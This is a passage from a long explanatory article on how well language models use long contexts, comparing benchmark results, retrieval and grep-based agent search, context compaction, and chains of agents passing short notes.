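If scores fall 2 points with each doubling of length, a model that starts at 84% reaches the 80% line at 4,000 tokens, and one that starts at 100% reaches it at about 1 million. A 16-point gain in score thus becomes a 256-fold gain in effective length. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 256-fold gain may think the lower-scoring model was useless beyond 4,000 tokens, when it would still have scored 74% at 32,000.

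The result also depends on the tasks, as any effective context length does. Gemini 2.5 Pro's June version reached 80% accuracy at 877,000 tokens by Epoch AI's measure, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 58% at 128,000 tokens on Google's eight-passage MRCR. The two benchmarks Epoch AI used were evidently much easier for the model. Since 877,000 tokens is most of a 1-million-token window, the trend could not have continued at the same rate without much larger windows or harder tests.

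### Questions about whole documents

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) tested 46 models on real documents instead of artificial conversations. Its 1,500 questions are in English and Chinese, with inputs of six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Some questions, such as one about a particular rule, depend mainly on one part of a document. Others, such as a request to find every pair of statements that contradict each other, depend on all of it.

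Most models did worse on longer documents, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. MiniMax-Text-01, with a window of 4 million tokens, scored 45.0 overall, while GPT-4o, with a window of 128,000, scored 49.4. Chen and colleagues cut the middle out of documents that didn't fit, so some of the decline in models with small windows came from the missing text.

Every model for which Chen and colleagues make this comparison scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions about the whole document than on questions about one part. Finding contradictions and errors, and keeping track of a long dialogue, were among the hardest kinds of task, with average scores below 49. Those abilities would be useful in an agent that reads a chemical plant's records. The exact differences between tasks are less meaningful because Chen and colleagues used different scoring rules for them.

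The question selection may also have hidden some of the effect of length. Five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted and answered questions, and people then picked and corrected the best. A question counted as hard enough if at least one of the five models got it wrong. This rule removes easy questions at both 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. If short documents produce more easy questions, the rule would make the two lengths look more alike than they are for ordinary users. It also lowers the overall scores, so a score of 74.5 at 8,000 tokens doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro fails a quarter of everyday questions about short documents.

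The October 2026 study *Beyond Context Length* tried to measure what else makes a question hard. Its questions come from 17 sources and have natural contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers marked the evidence and calculated two quantities:

$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L}, \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{H-S}{L-S}$$

*L* is the length of the context, *S* is the amount of evidence, and *H* is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last, all in tokens. If a context of 100,000 tokens has 600 tokens of evidence in three places spanning 50,000 tokens, the scope, *S* / *L*, is 0.6%, and the dispersion, (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*), is 49,400 / 99,400, or about 0.5. A third quantity, reasoning depth, is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. The question of which of two films came out first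 has a depth of 2, because the model can look up the two dates independently and then compare them.

The researchers gave the questions to four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They estimated how scores changed when one quantity went from fairly low to fairly high for the type of task (the 25th to the 75th percentile) and the others stayed the same:

| Quantity that increased | Change in score |
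|---|---|
| Scope | −2.1 points |
| Context length | −1.7 points |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 points |
| Dispersion | −1.1 points |

The longer contexts lowered scores by about 2.0 points when dispersion was high and 1.1 points when it was low. The study describes the first drop as a sharp decline, which seems too strong when the two drops differ by less than a point. Scope and dispersion had a larger effect together. Questions high in both scored 6.5 points below those low in both, after adjustment for task type and model.

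The effects also varied between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher on questions with more evidence. Half the questions needed less than 0.7% of the context, so even those with fairly high scope in this study needed far less of the input than OOLONG's questions, which require all of it. The study therefore can't show how much harder using the whole input is.

### Whether the gap is a passing engineering problem

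An optimist could make a good case that the gap between nominal and effective context length is temporary. Long inputs are a recent feature, training data contained few long texts, and developers had little reason to fix failures that few users encountered. Once developers trained models for long contexts, scores rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the eight-passage MRCR at lengths where models had failed badly a year earlier, and a newer model passes RULER at 4 million tokens. Willison suggested after Astra's results that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem. On this view, nothing in the design of attention prevents a model from using its whole window.

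For finding and distinguishing passages, this case is now very strong. Some loss remains near 1 million tokens, and it matters for long tasks. If a wrong passage scores 20%, Astra's score of 96.3% implies it returns the right one about 95% of the time. Assuming errors are independent, an agent that had to do this 20 times without a mistake would succeed in about 39% of tasks. But Astra had no measured loss between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so an agent could avoid most of the problem by using half its window.

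The GraphWalks results are the best evidence on the other side, because following links was still much harder than finding them, and the score fell by 12 points between 256,000 and 1 million tokens. But Mythos 5's shortfall was about a third smaller than Opus 4.8's at each length. Developers seem to be reducing this problem, though more slowly than the one in MRCR. If accumulated retrieval errors cause much of it, better retrieval should help here too.

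LongBench Pro suggests that length is often not the main obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 25.5 points short of a perfect score at 8,000 tokens and 28 points short at 256,000. Even if the choice of questions hides some of the effect of length, many of the failures at 256,000 tokens would probably have occurred in a short context too. Splitting such work among several agents with small contexts wouldn't remove those failures, and it would add handoffs.

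The 200 engineers' reports would fill Astra's window in less than four days, however well Astra uses it. After that, something has to choose which part of the record Astra reads.

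## Retrieval-augmented memory and the case for short contexts

With retrieval-augmented memory, a search selects which parts of a stored record the model reads. In principle this avoids handoff loss, because the full record survives, and attention loss, because the model reads little besides the evidence. It works only if the search finds what the task needs. Agents have become good enough at searching that some researchers now question whether models need long contexts at all.

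### One search before the answer

The simplest version has five steps:

1. A program cuts the record into pieces, often of a few hundred tokens each.
2. A small model converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The program stores these in an index.
3. When a question arrives, the small model converts it too, and the program scores every piece by its similarity to the question.
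4. The program puts the best few pieces in the context with the question.
5. The language model answers.

The usual score is the cosine similarity between the question's embedding *q* and the piece's embedding *c*:

$$\text{sim}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Attention compares queries and keys in a similar way, but it gives every token at least a little weight, while a search drops every piece below the cutoff. Some systems match words instead of embeddings, but they also drop every piece below the cutoff.

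Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, built a retrieval system from 609 news articles, about 1.2 million tokens in total. They split the articles into 6,296 pieces of up to 256 tokens each. A search that returns ten pieces gives the model about 2,600 tokens, or 0.2% of the collection.

### How misses compound

If a search finds each needed piece with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finds all *m* pieces with probability *p*ᵐ. When *p* is 90%, that probability is only 59% for five pieces and 35% for ten.

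Real searches can do much worse. Each of Banerjee and colleagues' questions needed two to four facts from different articles. The top ten pieces included at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. A search that missed each fact independently could produce similar figures. For example, if half the questions needed two facts, half needed three, and the search found each fact half the time, it would find at least one fact for 81% of questions and all of them for 19%.

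A model can sometimes answer correctly even when the search misses a fact. Given ten retrieved pieces, GPT-5 answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions correctly, perhaps because other articles repeated some of the missing facts or because it guessed well. Given the articles containing the evidence plus 20 others, it scored 86%. This comparison favors the long context because someone had already picked the right articles, while the search had to find them among all 609.

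A second experiment was fairer. Banerjee and colleagues took questions about research papers and gave each model either all of 11 papers or the three best-matching paragraphs from the same 11. Another model graded the answers to the 38 questions that had one:

| Model | All 11 papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.5 | 50.0 | 55.3 |
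| GPT-5.5 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7 | 47.4 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8 | 48.7 | 53.9 |

All five models did better when they read the full papers. Some of the margins were only two or three questions, but three other models also did better with full papers on a larger set of 200 questions. Retrieved paragraphs did worse partly because the questions identified a paper by its first author or a few words of its title, and a paragraph from the middle of the paper contains neither. Restoring the titles and abstracts helped four of the five models. An organization's records have the same weakness, since a paragraph that begins "the valve was replaced" is of little use without the name of the plant.

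*Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarizes an earlier benchmark, LaRA, in which models did better at reasoning and comparison with the full context, but better at detecting false claims and declining questions the documents couldn't answer with retrieval.

### Agents that search as they work

A single search uses only the question to select text that might be relevant. Suppose a manager asks who supplied the valve that failed in March. The search finds the failure report, which gives the valve's number as V-217. It may well miss the purchase order, which lists the supplier and V-217 but doesn't mention March or a failure. An agent that searches as it works can read the report, then search for "V-217" and find the order.

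Misses also compound less if the agent notices that a piece is missing and searches again. If the second search also has a 90% chance of finding a missing piece, the chance of finding any given piece rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of finding all five rises from 59% to 95%.

The tools can be very simple. Many agents use grep, a decades-old program that lists every line containing a given word or pattern. *ContextBench* (2026) found that repeated searches with basic commands recovered much of the code an agent needed to fix a software problem, and that more elaborate systems sometimes did worse. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about past conversations. Grep was generally more accurate, but the scores depended heavily on the program that connected the model to its tools.

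Those questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens or more. It tests whether a system can recall details, combine information from different conversations, keep track of dates, use the latest version of a fact and recognize when the history doesn't contain the answer.

Its successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), tests something closer to the knowledge of an experienced employee. It contains records of AI agents operating websites, such as an online shop's administration pages and an office service system, and 451 questions about what an agent should have learned there, including how pages change after an action, how to carry out common procedures and which problems keep recurring. The smaller version has about 25 million tokens of records and the larger about 115 million, which is more than the 200 engineers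 would write in a year and a half.

Each memory system had to return at most 200,000 tokens of evidence, from which a fixed small model then answered:

| Memory system | 25 million tokens | 115 million tokens | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| One embedding search | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| One search, with added notes on each record | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
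| Several searches planned by a model | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 |
| Codex, a coding agent, searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 |
| Coding agent with a guide to the files | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 |

The coding agents, which searched files, did far better than a single search, and their scores fell by only 1 to 5 points when the record was more than four times as long. But they also ran on GPT-5.4-mini, while a much smaller model planned the searches in the fourth row. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from searching files and how much from using a better model.

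Wu and colleagues also tested the system with only the records that contained the answer. Codex scored 89.7% on answerable questions, so most of its errors with the full record probably came from the search. But it scored only 51.7% on questions about recurring problems. Better search alone would not supply this sort of knowledge, which makes a long-serving plant operator valuable.

Agents can also find the right pages and still make errors that a short context does not fix. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), Lin, Low and colleagues gave agents clinical trial plans with a median length of 122 pages and asked them to fill in structured data. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and the other leading models nearly always opened at least 85% of the pages they needed. Yet on a scale that penalizes both missing and wrong entries, the best score was 67.4% for listing what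 a trial would measure and 58.7% for linking each measurement to the trial's objectives.

### Long tasks in short contexts

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, make the strongest case that agents can do without long contexts. Their motive is largely cost. They calculate that, on three open models, generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

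They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol with three ways of managing an agent's history:

- **Full history.** Every action and result stays in the context until the task ends.
- **Compaction at a threshold.** When the context reaches a set length, such as 12,000 tokens, the model writes a summary. A fresh context then starts with the original task and the summary.
- **Compaction after every action.** Each context contains the task and a description of the current state. The model takes one action, sees the result, updates the description and starts again.

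The best summaries were instructions for the remaining work rather than accounts of what had happened. They included a near-exact copy of the task, the plan, the next steps, the conditions for finishing, and the relevant facts or where to find them.

The researchers used six benchmarks of long tasks. These are the scores with the full history and with a 16,000-token limit, where compaction began at 12,000:

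| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, 16,000 | GPT 5.6 Sol, full history | GPT 5.6 Sol, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 70.0% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (the same in nine languages) | 66.3% | 64.3% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 47.2% | 48.3% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| FRAMES (questions across Wikipedia articles) | 81.0% | 79.6% | 90.2% | 87.1% |
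| BFCLv3 (tool use over several requests) | 62.0% | 61.5% | 39.5% | 39.0% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 79.3% | 79.3% | 73.9% | 74.5% |

The average change was −0.7 points for Opus and −1.1 for GPT. Across all the limits tested, from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, the changes ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT.

Compaction after every action worked nearly as well. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus rose from 70.0% to 70.2% and GPT fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. On Terminal-Bench, Opus rose from 47.2% to 51.8% and GPT fell from 87.6% to 84.3%, but Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Opus gained about four tasks and GPT lost about three. In the median run, the context peaked at about 9,000 tokens. Belcak and colleagues propose training models to work this way.

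These results are impressive, but most of the tasks weren't very long. On the five benchmarks for which the paper gives lengths, the median full history was between 7,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the longest was 200,000. With the 16,000-token limit, the median run compacted no more than twice. GPT's largest gain, 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, came with a 48,000-token limit, and more than half of those runs never compacted. Compaction can't have helped them, so some of the gain is probably chance. The single-action runs are a harder test because they rewrite the state at every step, but they still don't approach the millions of tokens in a long project.

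The results also depend on the model. At the 16,000-token limit, all five open models that Belcak and colleagues tested lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found similar differences between agents in data analysis. Compaction raised GPT-5.4's score by 6.4 points on one benchmark, but among agents that tended to stop early, it raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%.

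The savings are less certain than the accuracy. Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction makes the long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but their estimate assumes that providers charge less for shorter windows. At the listed prices, GPT's runs on SWE-bench Verified cost $168 with the full history and $184 to $203 with compaction.

### Long inputs in short contexts

For long inputs, Belcak and colleagues stored the documents as files. The agent could search them with grep and read up to about 8,000 characters at a time. They compared this selective reading with giving the model the full input:

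| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | GPT 5.6 Sol, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases and papers) | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| RULER | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
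| Counting-Stars (finding 32 numbers, all correct) | 65.1% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 81.2% |
| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |

The needle test used a 48,000-token limit, and the other tests used 16,000. Across all settings, Opus's scores changed by −0.4 to +40.0 points and GPT's by +1.0 to +30.9. Most of the selective runs never needed compaction, and the amount an agent read hardly grew as the documents got longer.

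The largest gains are weak evidence of how well models read. Opus 4.5's window holds 200,000 tokens, but the needle test ran to roughly 500,000, RULER used 256,000 and 500,000, and BABILong went up to 1 million, so the full-input runs can't have included all of that text. In those cases, selective reading gave Opus evidence that it otherwise never received. This is an advantage of retrieval, but it doesn't show that long contexts harm performance. GPT 5.6 Sol's window is large enough for most of these inputs, but its 80% on the needle test is surprisingly low, given that much weaker models had passed it years earlier. Its full-input runs may also have had a limit below the size of its window.

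The tools also change the task. RULER's common-words test is hard for a model that has to count without tools, but a one-line program can do it.

On the more realistic benchmarks, the selective agents wrote much more per question. With the full input, Opus wrote about 190 tokens per question on LOONG and fewer than 500 on AA-LCR. When it read selectively with the 16,000-token limit, it wrote about 4,200 and 3,000. Some of its 9-point and 19-point gains could have come from the extra reasoning. On LongBench v2, where both versions of Opus wrote about the same amount, the scores were almost equal. A fair test would give the full-input model the same tools and let it write as much. It would also use newer models. GPT-6 Astra is far better than GPT 5.6 Sol at telling similar passages apart in long contexts, so models given the full input may now do better than they did here.

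### Coin tosses and the searchable record

Belcak and colleagues give a counterexample to their own method. An agent repeatedly uses a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result, and later has to say how a particular toss came out. A summary of fixed size can't keep an unlimited number of outcomes, so compaction must eventually lose some.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, put this problem on a formal footing. They treat compaction as a one-way message. The sender has the full history, the receiver has only the message, and the question arrives after the sender has finished. They prove that the smallest adequate summary is exactly as large as the smallest adequate message in the corresponding communication problem, so known results about messages also apply to summaries. For *n* fair coin tosses and an error rate of at most ε, a standard result gives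 the minimum size *B* in bits:

$$B \ge n\,[1 - H(\varepsilon)], \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

A summary needs 1 million bits to correctly report the result of every one of 1 million fair coin tosses, and about 531,000 bits if one answer in ten can be wrong. Using a better model to write the summary cannot reduce these minimums.

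Real summaries can fall well short of what is possible at their size. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether a given item was on the list. Answers based on its summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for such questions, did much better at the same size.

Belcak and colleagues address the coin-toss problem by keeping every message in a file and giving the agent a tool to read it. An agent that needs toss 7,310 can look it up, and only that result enters the context. The limit applies to summaries that have to stand alone, and this one doesn't because the agent can also read the file. Tirmazi and colleagues say many agents already store their full history but continue from the summary alone. They estimate that one summary of 800,000 tokens by Claude Fable 5 would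 cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes, so making a new one from the full history for every question would be slow and expensive. Searching the stored history is much cheaper.

This answer seems right for coin tosses, and it greatly weakens the case that an agent must hold its whole history in context. But Belcak and colleagues tested summaries on their long tasks, not a searchable history. They tested selective reading on separate benchmarks, where the question was known from the start.

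### What the files preserve

In the long tasks, files also served as memory. When an agent fixes a program, its changes stay in the files after compaction, and the agent can inspect them in its next context. The summary only has to cover what the files don't show, such as which fixes have already failed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much this matters. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through, and replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent then had to finish with no more actions than the original run had left. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across summaries from 12 models, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5.

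For the coding tasks, they also removed the summary altogether:

| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, saved files only | Coding, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Three-quarters of the way through a coding task, an agent that kept its files but had no memory of its earlier work still succeeded 71.9% of the time. Adding a summary of that work raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points. In web search, most of what the agent has learned exists only in its context, so the summary must hold more information as the task goes on, and the success rate fell. Among the runs in which the agent gave up early, 57% had a summary that presented an unsettled conclusion as settled.

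Chen and colleagues' conditions were harsh, since a tenth of a coding history was often only a few hundred tokens and the limit on actions left little room to recover a lost fact. Belcak and colleagues' agents had more room, which is probably much of the reason they did better, but the same pattern appears in their results. FRAMES, in which an agent collects facts from several Wikipedia articles, is the only one of their six long-task benchmarks where compaction lowered both models' scores at every limit. An agent might avoid much of this loss by saving its findings to a file, if it recognized which ones were worth saving.

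### Knowing what to search for

A searchable record helps only an agent that knows to search it and can think of a suitable query. Benchmark questions specify what to look for, as in the needle test. LongBench v2 also supplies possible answers, and Belcak and colleagues told their agents to search for the names and claims in each one.

Grep is especially dependent on wording. It matches patterns regardless of relevance, as *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) points out, so an agent can waste steps on useless results. Grep can also miss the only useful line. A search for "corrosion" won't find a report that mentions only pitting on a valve, although a good agent may try several synonyms.

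Embeddings handle synonyms better but work less well when the connection takes more than one step. Banerjee and colleagues tested embedding search on questions like the one about Dresden and the opera house, where the evidence doesn't mention what the question asks about. To be sure of including the evidence, the search had to return 1,900 characters from a text of 10,000, and over 202,000 characters, about a fifth, from a text of 1 million.

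The plant manager with 300 overnight reports has no question to search with. A model that reads every report in one context might notice that one mentions pitting and another a slight drop in pressure on the same line, though it may still miss the connection. An agent with a search tool would have to suspect a problem before it looked. It could instead read all the reports a few at a time and keep notes, which would need neither a query nor a long context. But if it left the pitting out of its notes because the valve seemed to be working, the pressure drop in a later report would give it little reason to go back to the earlier one.

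## A chain of eight agents that pass on short notes

An agent that takes notes on 300 overnight reports has to decide what to write down before it knows what the reports show together. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how this affects learning. (Yinuo Liu, who ran the experiment on competing filler, is a different researcher.) A single agent played an unfamiliar game for eight lives, or attempts, and kept its whole history. In a chain of eight agents, each played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters, or about 50 words. With all six models tested, the chain learned less than the single agent.

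### Rules that fit in a note

Each of the 56 games, which Yibo Liu calls worlds, is a small program that shows a text screen and accepts short typed actions. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A row of five marks shows how far the player has come, and the score for a life is the highest mark reached.

One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps are off, dim, bright or blinking, which indicates the settings that the dials need. The other rules are:

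- Pressing one button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark.
- Pressing the other button completes the operation, but only if the dials match the lamps and the player has made one further move first.
- If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops.
- Four completions earn all five marks.

The designer's note for this world covers all of this in 261 characters, so the limit leaves enough room. The starting values and layout change from one life to the next, which makes a list of winning moves nearly useless to a successor. A model can't rely on its training either, because the names are made up.

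One of the weaker models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the designer's note and 0.6% without it. A player that knows the rules can nearly always win, so a low score mostly means that the player doesn't know them.

### What the chain lost

These are the average marks out of 5. The figures for the chain and the single agent cover lives 5 to 8, when both have had time to learn:

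| Model | No information | Chain | Single agent | Designer's note | Share of learning lost | Single agent's life that matches the chain's eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
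| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.41 marks with its history and 1.96 without it, a gain of 2.45. The chain, which passed on notes instead, scored 0.64 marks less than the single agent with its history, losing 26% of that gain. The chain reached the goal in 57% of its later lives, compared with 74% for the single agent.

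The last column compares learning speed. By its eighth agent, a chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after 2.5 to 4.1 lives. The chains learned more slowly, but they were still improving on average at that point.

### Three parts of the loss

The chain differs from the single agent in several ways at once. A new agent takes over each time, it receives only 300 characters, and the writer of those characters has seen only one life and the previous note. Yibo Liu ran two more kinds of chain to separate these effects:

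- **Full-record chain.** Each new agent receives the complete record of all earlier lives, meaning every screen and action. Nobody writes a note.
- **Rewritten-note chain.** Each new agent plays from a 300-character note, but when it writes the next note it can also read the complete record of earlier lives.

Let *M* be the single agent's score, *F* the full-record chain's, *C* the rewritten-note chain's and *R* the ordinary chain's. The handoff loss then splits into three parts:

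$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

Here *M* − *F* is the loss from changing the agent, *F* − *C* is the loss from compressing the record once, and *C* − *R* is the extra loss from compressing it repeatedly.

On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, *M* was 4.24, *F* was 4.29, *C* was 3.47 and *R* was 1.65. The total loss was 2.59 marks. Changing the agent accounts for 4.24 − 4.29, or −0.05, which is effectively zero. Compressing the record once accounts for 0.82, and compressing repeatedly accounts for 1.82, or 70% of the total. Yibo Liu ran the same comparison for two other models, each on its own ten worst worlds:

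| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total loss | Repeated compression's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 40% |

A fresh agent with the full record did about as well as the agent that had been present throughout, and GPT-6 Astra's fresh agents did slightly better. So dividing the work among identical agents didn't by itself cause any loss in this test. The weakest of the three models gained less from rewriting each note from the record, probably because it is worse at summarizing a full record.

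The 70% and 82% may be somewhat too high, because choosing the worlds with the largest measured losses tends to pick some where the ordinary chain was unlucky, and any new set of runs would score better there. Repeated compression still accounts for most of the loss. Over all 56 worlds, rewriting from the record recovered 0.39 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.64 marks of loss, or 61%. Over 29 worlds, it recovered 0.45 of GPT-6 Astra's 0.54.

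Agents in use today mostly compress repeatedly. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that existing agents build each new summary on the last one, and that each further compaction can only discard information. Keeping the full record and rereading it for every summary would avoid this, but only if the writer can use all of it. That was easy here because, if later screens are about as long as the opening ones, seven typical lives come to no more than about 11,000 tokens. A writer summarizing months of an organization's work would face the attention losses that the summary was supposed to avoid.

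### Why the notes leave out the rules

The lamps show how repeated compression loses a rule. Suppose a dim lamp means setting 1, a bright lamp means 2 and a blinking lamp means 3. In the first life the lamps are dim and bright, and the player happens to succeed with the dials at 1 and 2. It writes "set the dials to 1 and 2", which is wrong for the next life. The second player sees blinking and dim lamps, fails, and writes that the dials don't seem to matter. A reader with the full records of both lives could start to connect the lamps with the settings. But neither player mentioned the lamps in its note, because neither knew they mattered.

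Yibo Liu had a model check each note against a list of the world's facts. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly recorded 30% of the facts after the first life and 50% by the fifth, then stopped improving. A fact that was right in one note stayed right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. If those rates applied equally to every fact, the share of correct facts would settle at about 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, close to the observed level. On 12 mostly difficult worlds, the later notes contained 24% of the facts in the ordinary chain and 47% when the writer could read the full record.

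Theoretical work on chains of learners predicts something similar. In the model in Beppu (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, each learner observes some data, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and passes something on. After *n* learners with data *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the probability of a hypothesis *h* should be

$$P(h \mid d_1, \ldots, d_n) \propto P(h) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid h)$$

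If a learner passes on its probability for every hypothesis, the next learner can multiply each one by the probability of its own data under that hypothesis and get the same result as if it had seen all the data. The other probabilities are lost when a learner passes on only its best guess. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, tested this case with chains of people sorting eight blocks into two categories. Each person saw a machine test a few of the blocks and received the previous person's guess about all eight. In most conditions accuracy improved over the first generations and then leveled off, sometimes well short of perfect.

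In principle, then, a note that listed the possible rules and the evidence for each should work better. Yibo Liu tried several such requests. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on its ten worst worlds, with different limits on the length of the note:

| Request to the writer | 300 characters | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Revise the inherited note | 1.98 | – | – | – |
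| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Say what was verified and record what is unexplained | – | – | 3.49 | – |
| Ordinary request, but the writer reads the full record | 3.47 | – | 3.47 | – |

None of the instructions had nearly as large an effect as reading the record. A list of open questions can include only rules the writer has thought of, and no instruction gives the writer evidence from lives it hasn't seen.

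With 1,500-character notes, though, the ordinary chain recovered 84% of the loss, slightly more than the rewritten notes did with 300. A longer note has room for observations that the writer can't yet explain, such as which lamps were blinking. Real compaction summaries are usually much longer than 300 characters, so an ordinary summary would probably preserve most of what matters in worlds this small. But real projects have far more to record, so we can't estimate their loss from this experiment.

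Better instructions can help when the writer has the necessary information in front of it. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that uses simulated applications and can look up earlier results again. Repeated summaries made the agent less reliable, especially on longer tasks. With limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarizing it, or slightly better. With a limit of 2,000, summaries worked better overall, but agents often failed to notice that they had finished. When the researchers sampled the next action at the point where a run was about to end, the agent ended it 45% of the time with a summary and 77% with only the recent text. The researchers then raised performance by testing which summaries caused fewer blocked or repeated actions and improving the summarizing instructions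 accordingly. The writer in this study had just seen the steps it needed to describe better, whereas in the hidden worlds it often hadn't seen enough to know the rule.

### Stronger models and harder worlds

Handoffs do little harm when one life is enough to work out the rules. The chain lost an average of only 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol's single agent solved within two lives, compared with 0.62 on the 20 it first solved in its third or fourth life and 1.01 on the 23 it solved later or never. Handoffs also do little harm when a model can't learn a world even with its full history, because it has nothing useful to put in a note. The largest losses therefore occur on worlds that a model can only just learn.

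Different models lost the most on different worlds. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 2.23 marks on worlds with machines like the one with the lamps, and at most 0.22 on worlds about trading, caring for something or moving around a grid. The four weaker models learned little about the machines and lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks on those worlds. Their largest losses were on worlds that the stronger models found easy.

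Yibo Liu concludes that a stronger model moves the loss to harder worlds without removing it. The results support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. GPT-6 Astra lost less overall than GPT-6.1 Sol, though the difference could be chance, and a still stronger model might solve all 56 worlds in a life or two and lose almost nothing. Nobody has yet built the harder worlds needed to test whether it would lose as much there. But organizations tend to give their best people problems that take a long time to understand, so the prediction is plausible for the cases that matter most.

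### Chains of people

The experiment follows an earlier one with human players, in which the chains did much better. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues organized 80 people into ten chains of eight (*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, 2021). Each person played ten simple video games with two lives per game, then left a message for the next player. The researchers compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average individual, using about the same number of lives.

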